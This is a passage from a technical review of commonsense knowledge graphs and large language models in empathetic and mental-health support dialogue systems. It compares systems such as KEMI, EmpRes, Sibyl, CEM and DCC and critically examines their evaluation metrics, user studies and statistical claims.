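| HEAL | Reddit posts about distress and the replies to them | No check by clinicians described |
| COKE | GPT-3.5, starting from 400 ATOMIC events | Eight graduate students in social psychology |

MHKG contains 60.7 million links, about 341 for each event. It links two events if sentences resembling them appear close together in the same Reddit reply. Such a link has a weight that counts how often this happened, but no label for how the events are related. The graph can therefore be used to find that people mention panic and therapy together, but not whether the therapy is meant to help with the panic or caused it. The replies came from ordinary forum users, including those on forums about depression and suicide. The replies may be kind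 and well informed, but a high weight does not mean that the advice is good.

Tong and colleagues tested MHKG by having a model write the next sentence of a supportive reply. Adding the ten events most strongly linked to the previous sentence barely changed the scores. BLEU-1 went from 0.172 to 0.167, and four annotators' average rating for empathy went from 3.23 to 3.11 out of 5. With 20 events, the empathy rating fell to 2.99. Scores improved greatly only when the researchers included the linked event that matched the human's next sentence, which raised BLEU-1 to 0.348 and empathy to 3.41 but also gave the model a large hint about the answer. The graph contains useful events, but the researchers had no way to find them without already knowing the reply.

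HEAL is better organised for this purpose. It has about 22,000 nodes of five types: stressors (causes of distress), expectations (questions that people in distress commonly ask), responses, feedback and 41 affective states. Its 104,000 connections come from real exchanges, so a program can start from a stressor and look up how people have responded to it. Welivita and Pu report that replies drawn from HEAL were more diverse, empathetic and reliable than those of the comparison systems.

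Deng and colleagues built KEMI, a system that searches HEAL. A seeker's message is often too short to make a good search query, so KEMI first uses COMET to generate inferences for the same five relations as CEM. It then compares xReact with HEAL's affective states, xIntent with its stressors, and xWant, xNeed and xEffect with its responses. It also compares the message with HEAL's expectations. KEMI adds up the similarity scores, selects the connected group of nodes with the highest total, and gives that group to BlenderBot along with the conversation and COMET's inferences.

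Matching xIntent with stressors is questionable. Deng and colleagues treat xIntent as the cause of the seeker's situation, but people seldom intend what distresses them, such as losing a job or a parent.

In one conversation, a seeker wanted to help two friends who were arguing and asked what to say to one of them. KEMI retrieved a stressor from HEAL that was a list of words, including "parents" and "telling", with little connection to the quarrel. But the response it retrieved was to give her time to understand, and KEMI advised giving her "time and space", which was almost the same advice the human supporter gave. MISC, which used COMET's inferences but not HEAL, twice told the seeker to say that they were trying to help.

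KEMI scored higher than MISC on ESConv, and annotators preferred its replies overall in 70% of comparisons and MISC's in 18%. When Deng and colleagues removed HEAL, KEMI's score for predicting strategies fell from 24.7 to 20.0, and BLEU-2 fell from 8.31 to 7.98. When they removed COMET instead, the strategy score fell only to 23.3, but BLEU-2 fell to 7.60. The specialised knowledge in HEAL therefore seems to help mainly with choosing the kind of message to send, and the general commonsense knowledge from COMET with its content.

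BLEU-2 scores from different papers should not be used to rank these systems. The table shows how much the same two models' scores changed from one set of tests to another.

| Tests reported by | Liu and colleagues' model | MISC | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MISC* | 5.78 | 7.31 | |
| Zhao and colleagues | 7.02 | 6.57 | TransESC: 7.64 |
| Deng and colleagues | 5.52 | 7.62 | KEMI: 8.31 |

MISC's score varies by about one point, which is more than KEMI's lead over it. One reason is that MISC's developers used their own split of ESConv into training and test conversations, so Deng and colleagues retrained it on the standard split. Comparisons within a row are more trustworthy, but the table does not show whether KEMI is better than TransESC.

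Deng and colleagues also estimated whether KEMI's replies would make seekers feel better. They trained a language model to play the seeker and another to rate the intensity of the seeker's emotion. By this measure, KEMI's replies reduced intensity by 0.11 points on a five-point scale, the same as the human supporters' replies, while MISC's reduced it by 0.02. But they trained the simulated seeker on all of ESConv, including the test conversations, and did not measure any person's feelings. The result is weak evidence that KEMI relieves distress, though the method may be convenient for comparing versions of a system.

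COKE restores some of the detail about people and circumstances that ATOMIC's events leave out. If "PersonX misses calls from PersonY", PersonX may worry about work if the caller is an employer, or feel loved if it is a girlfriend. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite each of 400 ATOMIC events as five specific situations, such as "I will deliver a talk at the university tomorrow". The model then wrote the rest of a chain:

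situation → clue → thought → action and emotion

In COKE, the clue is a fact about the person or the circumstances that leads to the thought. Someone with plenty of public speaking experience may expect to do well, feel joyful and sleep soundly, while someone else may think "I may mess up the speech" and practise in front of a mirror. Each situation has both optimistic and pessimistic chains, so COKE can represent two people who react differently to the same event and, unlike ATOMIC's lists of reactions, give a reason for the difference.

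The graduate students in social psychology kept about 70% of what GPT-3.5 had written, revising it where necessary, which left COKE with 45,369 chains. They had relevant training, and their review is the most careful human check reported for any of these three projects. But social psychologists study how people in general think and behave towards one another, and do not necessarily have experience of treating patients. COKE covers school, work, travel, relationships and ordinary family life, with only six emotions: love, surprise, joy, sadness, anger and fear. It has no separate category for shame, guilt or loneliness, which are all common in conversations about distress.

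To extend COKE to new situations, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on it, much as Bosselut and colleagues had done with ATOMIC. For each seeker message in ESConv, their model generated one optimistic and one pessimistic thought, and the researchers added the main words from these to the conversation. Two experts rated replies in 30 conversations on a three-point scale. The average rating rose from 1.35 to 2.05 for suggestions and from 1.95 to 2.30 for identifying the problem. Adding actions instead of thoughts hardly changed either rating. The test was small, but the result is plausible because whether a situation distresses someone can depend on what they think it means, a principle that cognitive behavioural therapy also uses.

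More recent work has moved towards graphs of individual clients. *Graph2Counsel* (2026) generates synthetic counselling conversations from graphs of a client's psychology. Other researchers use graphs to test language models' knowledge. *MHGraphBench* (2026) compares models' answers with a curated mental health graph, and warns that its results are not evidence of clinical validity or safety.

### EmpRes and its user study

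Most of these systems were tested on existing conversations. In *Sentiment-guided Commonsense-aware Response Generation for Mental Health Counseling*, Srivastava, Naik and colleagues (2025) also gave their system, EmpRes, to users. They trained it to write the therapist's replies in HOPE, a set of 212 counselling sessions publicly available online. EmpRes combines GPT-2 with a graph of who said what and a second graph of COMET's inferences.

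EmpRes selects COMET's relations according to whether a client's message is positive or negative. If the message is positive, it uses xReact, xWant and xIntent to keep the client in a good mood. If the message is negative, it uses oReact and oWant, assuming that these describe what a therapist would feel and want for the client. That assumption does not fit ATOMIC's definitions. For "PersonX shouts at PersonY", oReact gives the feelings of the person who was shouted at. The rule also leaves out COMET's inferences about the client's own feelings when the client is upset and a therapist would most need them.

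Removing the graph of COMET's inferences from EmpRes lowered its ROUGE-L score from 11.80 to 10.73, and removing both graphs lowered it to 9.26. So COMET's inferences helped EmpRes match the wording of real therapists, despite the questionable rule. In an expert evaluation with a licensed clinical psychologist, the replies averaged 2.70 out of 5 for positive impact, 2.80 for commonsense understanding and 2.60 for therapeutic appropriateness. Srivastava and colleagues say that competing systems scored lower, but these are still poor scores for a system meant to talk to people with mental health problems.

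The users were much more positive. The researchers invited 55 people aged 20 to 40, from various backgrounds and places, to take part voluntarily and anonymously, chatting with EmpRes in a controlled setting and filling in a survey after each interaction. Of the participants, 91% rated EmpRes significantly or substantially effective in providing mental health support, 80% were satisfied, and just over 85% said they would probably keep using it and recommend it.

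The 91% figure represents about 50 of 55 people. Even if they had been a random sample of potential users, the true figure could plausibly be between about 80% and 96%. The paper does not explain how the researchers found the participants, or whether any of them had a mental health problem or were looking for help. Curious volunteers may judge a chatbot more kindly than people who need it. The study also had no comparison group, so a different chatbot or a sympathetic friend might have scored just as well.

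The survey results on errors are hard to reconcile. Srivastava and colleagues first report that 20% of users noticed possible hallucinations (statements the system had made up), and later that about 76% reported occasional minor ones. The figures may refer to different levels of severity, but the paper does not say so. If the higher figure is right, most people who called EmpRes effective had also noticed hallucinations.

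The main limitation is that users judged EmpRes "effective" from their own impressions, and the study reports no measure of symptoms. People can enjoy a conversation, feel understood and want to come back without becoming less depressed or anxious. They can also dislike a conversation that helps them, since a good counsellor sometimes asks about things a client would rather avoid. To test for a clinical benefit, researchers would need to recruit people with a known level of symptoms, randomly assign them to EmpRes or an alternative, and compare their symptoms weeks or months later. They could use short clinical questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. Srivastava and colleagues describe EmpRes as a way to steady clients before treatment, and testing even that more modest aim would require measuring how clients felt before and after using it.

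Kearns tested a more cautious system that suggests replies to a trained care provider, who can reject a bad suggestion before a patient sees it. Nurses and psychologists used it to deliver problem-solving therapy, a structured method of working through practical difficulties, to two virtual patients. The suggestions made the providers' empathic responses more accurate and helped them reply faster. Because the patients were scripted, the study could not measure whether anyone's health improved.

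## Large language models as a supplement or replacement

Most of the systems described so far generate replies with small models, such as the 90-million-parameter BlenderBot behind MISC. Large language models (LLMs) are trained on far more text and can often infer feelings and causes without a separate graph. Lee and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, research on mental health dialogue moved from specialised models with explicit knowledge components to general-purpose LLMs.

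Researchers have tried three designs. They write COMET's inferences into an LLM's prompt, fine-tune an LLM to reason with those inferences before it replies, or leave COMET out and have an LLM write its own inferences. If *x* is the conversation, *k* is COMET's inferences, *a* is an analysis that the LLM writes and *y* is the reply, the probabilities are:

COMET in the prompt: *p*(*y* | *x*, *k*)

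Fine-tuning to reason with COMET: *p*(*a* | *x*, *k*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *k*, *a*)

The LLM's own inferences: *p*(*a* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*)

### COMET's inferences in a prompt

COMET outputs a relation and a phrase, such as xReact and "depressed", so a program has to turn them into a sentence for the prompt, which is the text an LLM reads before it writes. In *Commonsense-Aware Prompting for Controllable Empathetic Dialogue Generation*, Liu and Kilicoglu (2022) used templates to produce sentences such as "As a result, PersonX feels depressed." They added sentences for ten relations to ESConv conversations and trained BART, which is much smaller than an LLM, to write the next message.

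The sentences raised BART's ROUGE-L score from 14.15 to 15.31. When the researchers started from the BART version of COMET, the score was 16.23 without the added sentences and 17.79 with them. By this measure, starting from a model trained on the graph helped more than adding the graph's inferences, and doing both worked best.

Chen and colleagues used a similar method with LLMs. The table shows their prompt for the speaker who had burned their hair.

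| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Analyse the emotion, identify its cause, then reply empathetically |
| Examples | Five complete conversations from the training data |
| Conversation | The speaker's two messages about the burned hair and the listener's reply between them |
| xIntent | "He tends to look nice" |
| xNeed | "He needs to have a haircut" |
| xWant | "He wants to fix his hair" |
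| xEffect | "The effect is that he ends up burning his hair" |
| xReact | "He feels embarrassed" |

These sentences add little. The speaker had already mentioned the accident and the embarrassment, and most LLMs could guess the haircut and the wish to fix the hair. The template also turns an intention, to look nice, into a habit. All the published examples call the speaker "he", which is confusing in the conversation about the unfinished bathroom, where "he" is also the speaker's husband.

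### Models that write out their reasoning

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7b, a 7-billion-parameter LLM, to write a short analysis before each reply. In this analysis, the model identifies the speaker's emotion, quotes the words that explain it, states whether the listener is glad or sorry, and chooses between reassurance and sympathy. In the burned hair example, the model identified embarrassment, quoted the description of the accident and chose reassurance. It then replied that the hair would grow back and that a haircut might help.

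Without COMET's sentences, this model's emotion accuracy fell from 52.73% to 45.91% and its BLEU-2 score from 10.54 to 9.14, so the model had probably learned to use them. Its human rating for empathy also fell, from 4.51 to 3.92 out of 5. But the paper gives the same four human ratings for a version without the five example conversations. One of the two rows is probably a copying error, so the human ratings are weak evidence.

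Other researchers leave COMET out. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) prompts the LLM to describe the seeker's situation, how the seeker interprets it, the emotions that may follow, and a plan for the reply. ATOMIC has no relation for a person's interpretation of an event, so this prompt covers something COMET's standard inferences miss.

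*MENDER* (Hossain, Priya and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for counselling victims of crime that keeps ATOMIC's relation names but has an LLM write the inferences. In one example, a woman says that her boss has changed her shift and is harassing her. Under xReact, the LLM writes that she feels uncomfortable and unsafe, which fits. But it does not keep to the definition of xNeed, which covers what a person needed before the event. It writes that she should gather evidence, which is advice about what to do next.

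Removing these inferences lowered the system's BLEU-4 score from 9.31 to 7.99 and its accuracy in expressing emotion from 36.79 to 32.24. Hossain and colleagues did not test COMET's inferences in their place, so the result supports making inferences explicit but gives little evidence about which source to use. *Empathy-R1* (2025) reports a similar test for long replies about mental health. Training the model to analyse emotions, causes and intents before replying brought its replies closer to professionals' answers, although ROUGE-L was slightly higher without the analysis.

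A small model can also use both COMET and an LLM. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Rational Sensibility*, object that COMET generates each relation separately, so its inferences can contradict one another, and that it takes only one person's point of view. They asked an LLM to act as a psychologist and analyse the whole conversation, then gave its analysis to a BART model along with COMET's inferences. Adding the analysis raised emotion accuracy from 48.69% to 51.30%. An LLM with 8 billion parameters was as useful for this as one with 72 billion. Sun and colleagues did not test a version without COMET, so COMET's inferences may have been redundant once the model had the LLM's analysis.

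### Sibyl and the direction of the conversation

In *Sibyl*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) make two objections to COMET. First, most dialogue systems give COMET only the last message, so it can misjudge a feeling that depends on earlier messages. Second, COMET does not anticipate where the conversation is going. Many different replies can suit the same conversation, and each goes with different inferences. Wang and colleagues argue that inferences drawn only from the conversation so far therefore include many that are irrelevant to a good next reply and can mislead an LLM.

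Sibyl generates four inferences about a conversation: the likely cause of the listener's next message, what may happen next, the speaker's emotion, and the listener's intention in replying. First, GPT-4o writes the four inferences from a conversation and the human listener's reply. LLaMA models are then trained to write the same inferences from the conversation alone. The training loss is the same as COMET's, but the input is a whole conversation instead of a short event, and the target is a sentence written by an LLM instead of a phrase written by a crowdworker. Five annotators checked 400 of GPT-4o's inferences and judged at least 89% of each kind reasonable.

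In one example, a speaker is lonely because all their friends live abroad, and is thinking of joining a group for local mothers. Given COMET's inferences, LLaMA generated a question about whether the speaker lived in a big city or a small town. Sibyl's inferences were that the listener would want to encourage the speaker and would mention benefits for the children too. Given these, LLaMA generated the reply that the speaker could make friends for themselves and their children, which is very close to what the human listener said.

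Sibyl does not have access to the next message when it is in use, so it bases its predictions on how listeners in the training data usually replied, and it may offer encouragement when a question would be better. Its higher scores for matching human wording partly reflect this training. When Wang and colleagues removed the predicted intention, BLEU-2 fell from 9.25 to 7.05 on EmpatheticDialogues. LLaMA without any inferences scored 5.95, so about two-thirds of Sibyl's gain depended on the predicted intention. Removing the speaker's emotion lowered the score only to 9.12. Sibyl seems to help mainly by planning the reply, much as MISC's strategies do, and less by adding knowledge about the user.

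### Symbolic knowledge distillation

An LLM can also write the graph itself. In symbolic knowledge distillation, researchers show an LLM a few ATOMIC-style triples and have it generate many new events and inferences. People rate a sample of these, and a smaller model called a critic learns from the ratings to estimate whether a triple is sound. The researchers keep a triple only if the critic's score is above a threshold:

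keep (*e*, *r*, *i*) if *c*(*e*, *r*, *i*) ≥ τ

Here *c* is the critic's score for event *e*, relation *r* and inference *i*, and τ is the threshold. The researchers can then train a small COMET model on the remaining triples. The method is called "symbolic" because the LLM's knowledge passes to the small model as readable text.

Suppose an LLM generates 1,000 triples, of which 750 are sound, and the critic keeps 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the others. The graph then has 675 sound triples and 50 poor ones, which raises its accuracy from 75% to 93% but loses 75 sound triples. If the critic was trained mostly on common situations, the lost triples may include many of the unusual but true reactions that a system for distressed people needs. A higher threshold would make the graph more accurate but could remove more of these reactions.

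COKE, described in the previous section, follows the same pattern but uses graduate students instead of a critic. Sibyl also passes an LLM's knowledge to a smaller model, but it makes each inference for a single conversation and does not build a reusable graph. *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach, prompting an LLM to add ATOMIC-style knowledge to individual messages from five dialogue datasets, including EmpatheticDialogues. The rewritten messages were on average 35% longer than the originals, despite instructions to keep them concise. This could be a drawback in emotional support, where longer messages are not necessarily better.

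A graph made by an LLM is much cheaper to extend than one written by crowdworkers, but it inherits the LLM's assumptions. If the LLM already makes commonsense inferences well, a graph of its output is useful mainly to smaller models.

### The same LLM with and without COMET

The most direct test is to give one LLM the same conversations with and without COMET's inferences. Chen and colleagues did this with gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, and had people rate replies to 200 conversations. Its replies averaged 4.12 out of 5 for empathy without COMET, 4.15 with inferences from the last message, and 4.27 with inferences from the cause of the emotion. Informativeness rose more, from 4.01 to 4.43 with the cause-based inferences. But the highest empathy rating of these versions, 4.30, came from asking the model to think about the user's emotion and situation first, without COMET.

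Wang and colleagues tested newer models, prompting GPT-4o without further training and fine-tuning two smaller models, LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Flan-T5-xl. The table shows some of their results. GPT-4o rated empathy and supportiveness on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Model and dataset | Measure | No inferences | COMET | Sibyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, EmpatheticDialogues | Empathy | 2.171 | 2.176 | 2.176 |
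| GPT-4o, ESConv | Supportiveness | 1.983 | 1.979 | 1.984 |
| LLaMA 3.1, EmpatheticDialogues | Empathy | 1.849 | 1.747 | 2.396 |
| LLaMA 3.1, ESConv | Supportiveness | 1.376 | 1.944 | 1.958 |
| Flan-T5-xl, EmpatheticDialogues | ROUGE-L | 20.73 | 14.96 | 23.09 |

Adding inferences from COMET or Sibyl made no meaningful difference to the ratings of GPT-4o's replies. GPT-4o judged its own replies, so the ratings are imperfect, but they give no reason to think it needed the inferences. More reasoning did not reliably help either. When GPT-4o worked out the user's state in several steps before replying, its empathy rating on EmpatheticDialogues fell to 1.792.

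The smaller models' results are mixed. COMET greatly improved LLaMA's supportiveness on ESConv but slightly lowered its empathy on EmpatheticDialogues. It made Flan-T5-xl much worse. The size of that drop is surprising because a fine-tuned model should be able to learn to ignore useless sentences. The training setup may be partly responsible.

Human annotators also compared the LLaMA versions on 200 ESConv conversations. Overall, they preferred Sibyl to COMET in 39.4% of comparisons and COMET to Sibyl in 29.0%. Against LLaMA without any inferences, Sibyl won 37.4% and lost 30.1%. Sibyl's lead was slightly larger over COMET than over plain LLaMA, which suggests that COMET did not improve LLaMA's replies overall. For suggestions, however, Sibyl led plain LLaMA by 35 percentage points and the COMET version by 19, so COMET may help a smaller LLM give useful suggestions.

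Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less direct. *EmoStance* (Jin, Ge and Tian, 2026) presents a system that predicts what attitude the next reply should take, such as concern or encouragement, and steers Mistral-7B accordingly. The researchers compared it with several other systems, all rebuilt on Mistral-7B. Excluding ties and cases where the annotator liked neither reply, annotators preferred EmoStance to plain Mistral-7B in 54.4% of judgments, to CASE, which uses COMET, in 78.4%, and to Sibyl in only 42.6%.

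These results suggest that the COMET-based version was worse than the same LLM on its own. The 95% confidence intervals for plain Mistral-7B (44.2% to 64.3%) and CASE (69.5% to 85.3%) do not overlap. But nobody compared the two directly, and CASE has other components that may have transferred poorly to an LLM. Jin and colleagues warn that the rebuilt systems are not exact copies of the originals. Sibyl's apparent advantage over plain Mistral-7B is also uncertain, because their intervals overlap.

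None of these tests uses a current leading model. GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, dates from 2024. Newer models are much better at reading context, so COMET would probably help them even less, but researchers would need to repeat the comparison to find out.

### Reasons to keep a graph

One reason to use COMET instead of an LLM is its smaller size. The BART version of COMET takes up about 0.8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a 7-billion-parameter LLM needs about 14 gigabytes, or 3.5 if compressed to half a byte per parameter. On a cheap phone or an old computer, a small dialogue model with COMET may be the only practical choice. Running it locally also keeps private conversations off a company's servers, but a compressed LLM can do the same on better hardware, so privacy alone does not require a graph.

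Small models are also faster. DCC takes about a third as long per reply as the fastest version of EmoStance on the same type of graphics card. Users would hardly notice the difference, but it could matter to a service with many users. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* leaves combining DCC with LLMs to future work.

Control is another reason to keep using knowledge graphs. Lee and colleagues note that many real-world applications still use rules or older neural models because they are more predictable, though less flexible in conversation. A fixed set of relations makes it easier to check a system's inferences. For example, a developer could list every xIntent phrase the system produced over a month and block those that blame the user, such as "to avoid responsibility".

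However, COMET can give an LLM worse information than it already has. An LLM that reads the whole conversation about the unpaid restaurant bills can infer that the speaker is annoyed. If the prompt also includes COMET's "happy", the LLM must resolve the contradiction. Cause-based queries and filters reduce this risk, but they depend on interpreting the conversation well, which is the LLM's main strength.

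On this evidence, COMET is worth trying with a small model, especially one that has to run on modest hardware. With a strong LLM, it is better to start without COMET and add it only if a test on the same model shows an improvement.

### Whether a visible inference shaped the reply

Supporters of graphs often argue that people can inspect the inferences, but an LLM can also write its inferences in plain language. In either case, a clinician who sees "feels guilty" beside a reply can at least judge whether the system has understood the person. The argument therefore favours explicit inferences in general rather than graphs in particular. Some of COMET's inferences also do not come from triples that people can check.

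A visible inference may also have had no effect on the reply. Liu and Kilicoglu give an example in which GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter LLM, responds to the speaker whom a drunk driver nearly ran off the road. Without added knowledge, GPT-J generated "Why was it your fault?" When the prompt included the inference that the speaker reacted with guilt, it generated "Are you still angry at them?" The second question is kinder, but it is about anger rather than guilt, so someone who saw only the inference would not have predicted it.

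Similarly, in the burned hair example, Chen and colleagues gave ChatGPT two sets of COMET's inferences, both of which mentioned a haircut. With one set it suggested trying new hairstyles, and with the other it said only that the hair would grow back. In the harassment example from Hossain and colleagues, the system's notes and its reply contain different phone numbers for a national mental health helpline, so a supervisor who checked only the notes would have approved a number that the user never received.

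Hossain and colleagues use a filter that comes closer to measuring influence. It compares the probability of the reference reply, *R*, with and without an inference *z*:

*p*(*R* | *z*, *x*) / *p*(*R* | *x*) > 0.9

A ratio above 1 means the inference made the reply more likely. The threshold of 0.9 is lenient because an inference can pass even if it makes the reply up to 10% less likely. The filter also needs the reference reply, which a live system would not have, and it uses a different model from the one that writes the final reply.

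A developer could instead calculate the ratio for the system's own reply, using the model that wrote it. If the ratio is close to 1, the reply was about as likely without the inference. The developer could also change the inference and generate the reply again with the same settings. If replacing "guilty" with "relieved" leaves the reply unchanged, the word probably had little influence. If the reply changes to match, the inference matters, and an error in it could reach the user.

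## How much the graph improves replies

On EmpatheticDialogues, COMET's inferences help a small dialogue model predict the speaker's emotion label. The evidence that people find the model's replies more empathetic is much weaker. Most of the evidence comes from CEM and two later systems, DCC and IAMM. All three systems' scores partly reflect design choices unrelated to the graph, and DCC and IAMM also use information that a real system would not have.

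### What the scores measure

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the human listener's reply. For a conversation *x* and a reply of *n* words, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁))

Lower perplexity is better. If a model gives the three words of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10, the same as if the model had been choosing evenly among ten words each time.

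Perplexity measures how well a model predicts an existing reply, so it does not assess the reply the model itself would write. It also gives better scores to models that assign high probability to stock phrases. *An Iterative Associative Memory Model for Empathetic Response Generation* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IAMM, gives the example of a speaker who is ashamed of their grades. "I am so sorry to hear that" may get a better perplexity than a reply that mentions grades, although it is less relevant. Large differences in perplexity can still be informative. Rashkin and colleagues tested four versions of a model that writes its own replies, and perplexity ranked them in the same order as human ratings of empathy. The best version had a perplexity of 21.24 and an empathy rating of 3.25 out of 5, and the worst had 27.96 and 2.31. The top three versions' empathy ratings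 were too close to separate.

Distinct-n measures how varied a model's replies are. It is the number of different *n*-word sequences in all the replies divided by the total number of *n*-word sequences, usually given as a percentage. Distinct-1 counts single words and Distinct-2 counts pairs. A model that gives everyone the same reply scores close to zero, but one that produces random words scores very well, so Distinct-n does not measure whether the replies are relevant.

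It also penalises long replies, because common words recur as a text gets longer. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction:

corrected score = *N* / (*V* × [1 − ((*V* − 1)/*V*)^*C*])

Here *N* is the number of different words in the replies, *C* is the total number of words, and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the expected number of different words if every word were equally likely. Across ten ways of generating replies, the original score correlated with human ratings of diversity at 0.67 on one dataset and 0.56 on another. The correction raised these correlations to 0.70 and 0.60.

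Emotion accuracy is the share of conversations whose emotion label the model predicts correctly. With 32 labels, random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. Some labels are almost impossible to tell apart, and Rashkin and colleagues suggest that researchers could merge them. In their table of the three content words speakers used most for each emotion, "afraid" and "terrified" share all three, "scared", "night" and "I'm". Emotion accuracy also tests only the part of the system that predicts the label, so a system can get the label right and still write a poor reply.

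In a pairwise preference test, evaluators read a conversation and two possible replies, then choose the better one or call it a tie. Sabour and colleagues prefer this to scores from 1 to 5 because people use such scales differently. The test is the most direct of the four measures, but the evaluators read someone else's conversation, and the reply they choose may still be bad.

### CEM with and without its parts

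Sabour and colleagues compared CEM with earlier systems and with versions of CEM each missing one part. The multi-task Transformer in the table is a similar network without the graph, trained to write replies and predict the emotion label.

| System | Emotion accuracy | Perplexity | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 39.11% | 36.11 | 0.66 | 2.99 |
| CEM without xReact | 33.76% | 36.49 | 0.56 | 2.52 |
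| CEM without the other four relations | 36.42% | 36.63 | 0.56 | 2.47 |
| CEM without the diversity loss | 38.82% | 35.60 | 0.48 | 1.96 |
| Multi-task Transformer | 33.57% | 37.75 | 0.41 | 1.67 |
| MIME | 31.36% | 37.09 | 0.47 | 1.90 |
| MoEL | 30.62% | 36.93 | 0.44 | 2.10 |

The graph most clearly improves emotion accuracy. Without xReact, CEM's accuracy fell from 39.11% to 33.76%, about the same as the multi-task Transformer's. Removing the other four relations lowered it by less. However, these versions also lack the encoders that process the inferences, so part of the drop could come from the smaller network. Sabour and colleagues do not report testing CEM with inferences from unrelated conversations, which would have separated the two explanations.

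CEM's lead over earlier systems is less certain. Sabour and colleagues measured MoEL's accuracy at 30.62%, but Lin and colleagues, who built MoEL, had reported 38%, almost as high as CEM's.

The diversity scores depend partly on CEM's diversity loss, which discourages stock phrases and does not use the graph. Without this loss, Distinct-1 fell from 0.66 to 0.48, close to the 0.47 of MIME, which has no graph. Distinct-1 also fell to 0.56 when Sabour and colleagues removed either group of inferences, so the graph and the loss may work together. The inferences may give the model something to mention in place of a stock phrase. The comparison does not include a model trained with the diversity loss but no graph, which researchers would need to test this.

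Reply length also inflates CEM's lead in diversity. CEM's replies average 9.6 words and MIME's 12.8, which comes to about 50,000 and 67,000 words over the 5,255 test cases. Their Distinct-1 scores therefore correspond to roughly 330 and 315 different words, a very small vocabulary for answering thousands of different messages. CEM's score is 40% higher than MIME's, but CEM used only about 5% more different words. With the corrected score and a vocabulary of 30,522 words, the size used in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, CEM's lead is about 16%.

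The fairest estimate of the graph's effect probably comes from comparing the multi-task Transformer with CEM trained without the diversity loss, since both learned only to write replies and predict emotion labels. Perplexity falls from 37.75 to 35.60, so each word of the human reply became about 6% more probable on average. Emotion accuracy rises by 5.25 points and Distinct-1 by 0.07. The improvements are modest, and CEM's additional layers may account for some of them.

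### Human preferences for CEM

Sabour and colleagues also sampled 100 pairs of replies and had three crowdworkers judge each pair. The table gives the percentage of judgments favoring CEM, then the percentage favoring the other system. The rest were ties.

| CEM compared with | Coherence | Empathy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoEL | 53.6 / 37.6 | 52.0 / 38.0 | 61.0 / 30.6 |
| MIME | 52.0 / 42.3 | 50.3 / 41.6 | 48.6 / 45.0 |
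| EmpDG | 46.3 / 42.6 | 54.3 / 33.3 | 47.6 / 43.3 |

CEM won every comparison, and the workers agreed moderately well (Fleiss's kappa of 0.41 to 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement). Sabour and colleagues suggest that MIME did well on informativeness because some workers judged its longer replies more informative.

Some of these leads are less certain than the paper suggests. It reports CEM's lead over MIME in empathy as significant at the 5% level. The percentages match 151 and 125 judgments out of 300, and a two-sided sign test on those numbers gives a *p*-value of about 0.13, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 13% of the time if workers had no preference. The test also treats three opinions about the same pair as independent, which probably makes the lead look more certain than it is. The leads in empathy over MoEL and EmpDG are much stronger.

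A more basic problem is that the workers never compared CEM with a version without COMET's inferences. They preferred CEM to systems that lacked its graph, diversity loss and extra layers, so we can't tell from their preferences which of these made the difference.

### The 2026 comparison of DCC and CEM

*Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* reports that DCC, which also takes the situation description as input, had higher emotion accuracy than CEM (46.09% vs. 39.11%) and a higher Distinct-1 score (1.03 vs. 0.66). Perplexity was almost the same (36.13 for DCC and 36.11 for CEM).

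DCC also gives the diversity loss more weight than CEM does, 2.0 instead of 1.5. This probably explains only part of the gain in diversity, because Distinct-1 fell to 0.73 when DCC's filter for COMET's relations was removed. Without the component that combines inferences from the conversation with those from the description, emotion accuracy fell to 36.59%, below CEM's. The paper warns that small differences may be due to chance, because each version was trained only once.

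Better label prediction did not clearly make the replies more empathetic. In July 2026, the LLM DeepSeek-V3.2 compared DCC's and CEM's replies to 500 test cases. It judged each pair once in each order, and a system won only if preferred both times. Three people also judged 100 pairs without knowing which system had written which reply, and the majority decided. The table gives percentages for DCC, CEM and ties.

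| Criterion | LLM judge, 500 pairs | Human majority, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 25.0 / 28.8 / 46.2 | 48 / 37 / 15 |
| Relevance | 29.8 / 18.2 / 52.0 | 50 / 43 / 7 |
| Coherence | 28.8 / 20.8 / 50.4 | not tested |
| Informativeness | 20.4 / 13.2 / 66.4 | not tested |
| Overall | 33.0 / 29.0 / 38.0 | 42 / 39 / 19 |

The LLM's judgments slightly favored CEM for empathy, while those of the three human judges favored DCC, but neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.278 for the human judges). The human judges agreed with each other on empathy hardly more often than chance (kappa = 0.064), and on overall quality slightly less often than chance.

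The human test was also too small to rule out a useful improvement. DCC won 48 of the 85 pairs that were not ties (56%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 67%). It would have needed about 53 wins for a significant result.

The LLM judge did find significant advantages for DCC in relevance, coherence and informativeness. These may partly come from the situation description, which DCC used to write its replies and CEM did not. The judge also saw the description when deciding which reply was more relevant, so DCC's reply could be judged more relevant for mentioning something the speaker had not yet said in the conversation.

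### Scores that depend on the situation description

IAMM has the highest emotion accuracy in DCC's published comparison, at 55.92%, followed by SDAM at 52.45% and DCC at 46.09%. All three take the situation description as input. The best of the other systems reached 42.59%.

The description makes the task much easier because workers wrote it to fit an emotion word they had already chosen. The conversation came afterwards, and the speaker may not have reached the emotional part when the system has to reply.

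IAMM looks for words that connect each message with the description, with earlier messages and with words it has already stored. It does the same with COMET's inferences. It then makes four predictions of the emotion and multiplies their probabilities:

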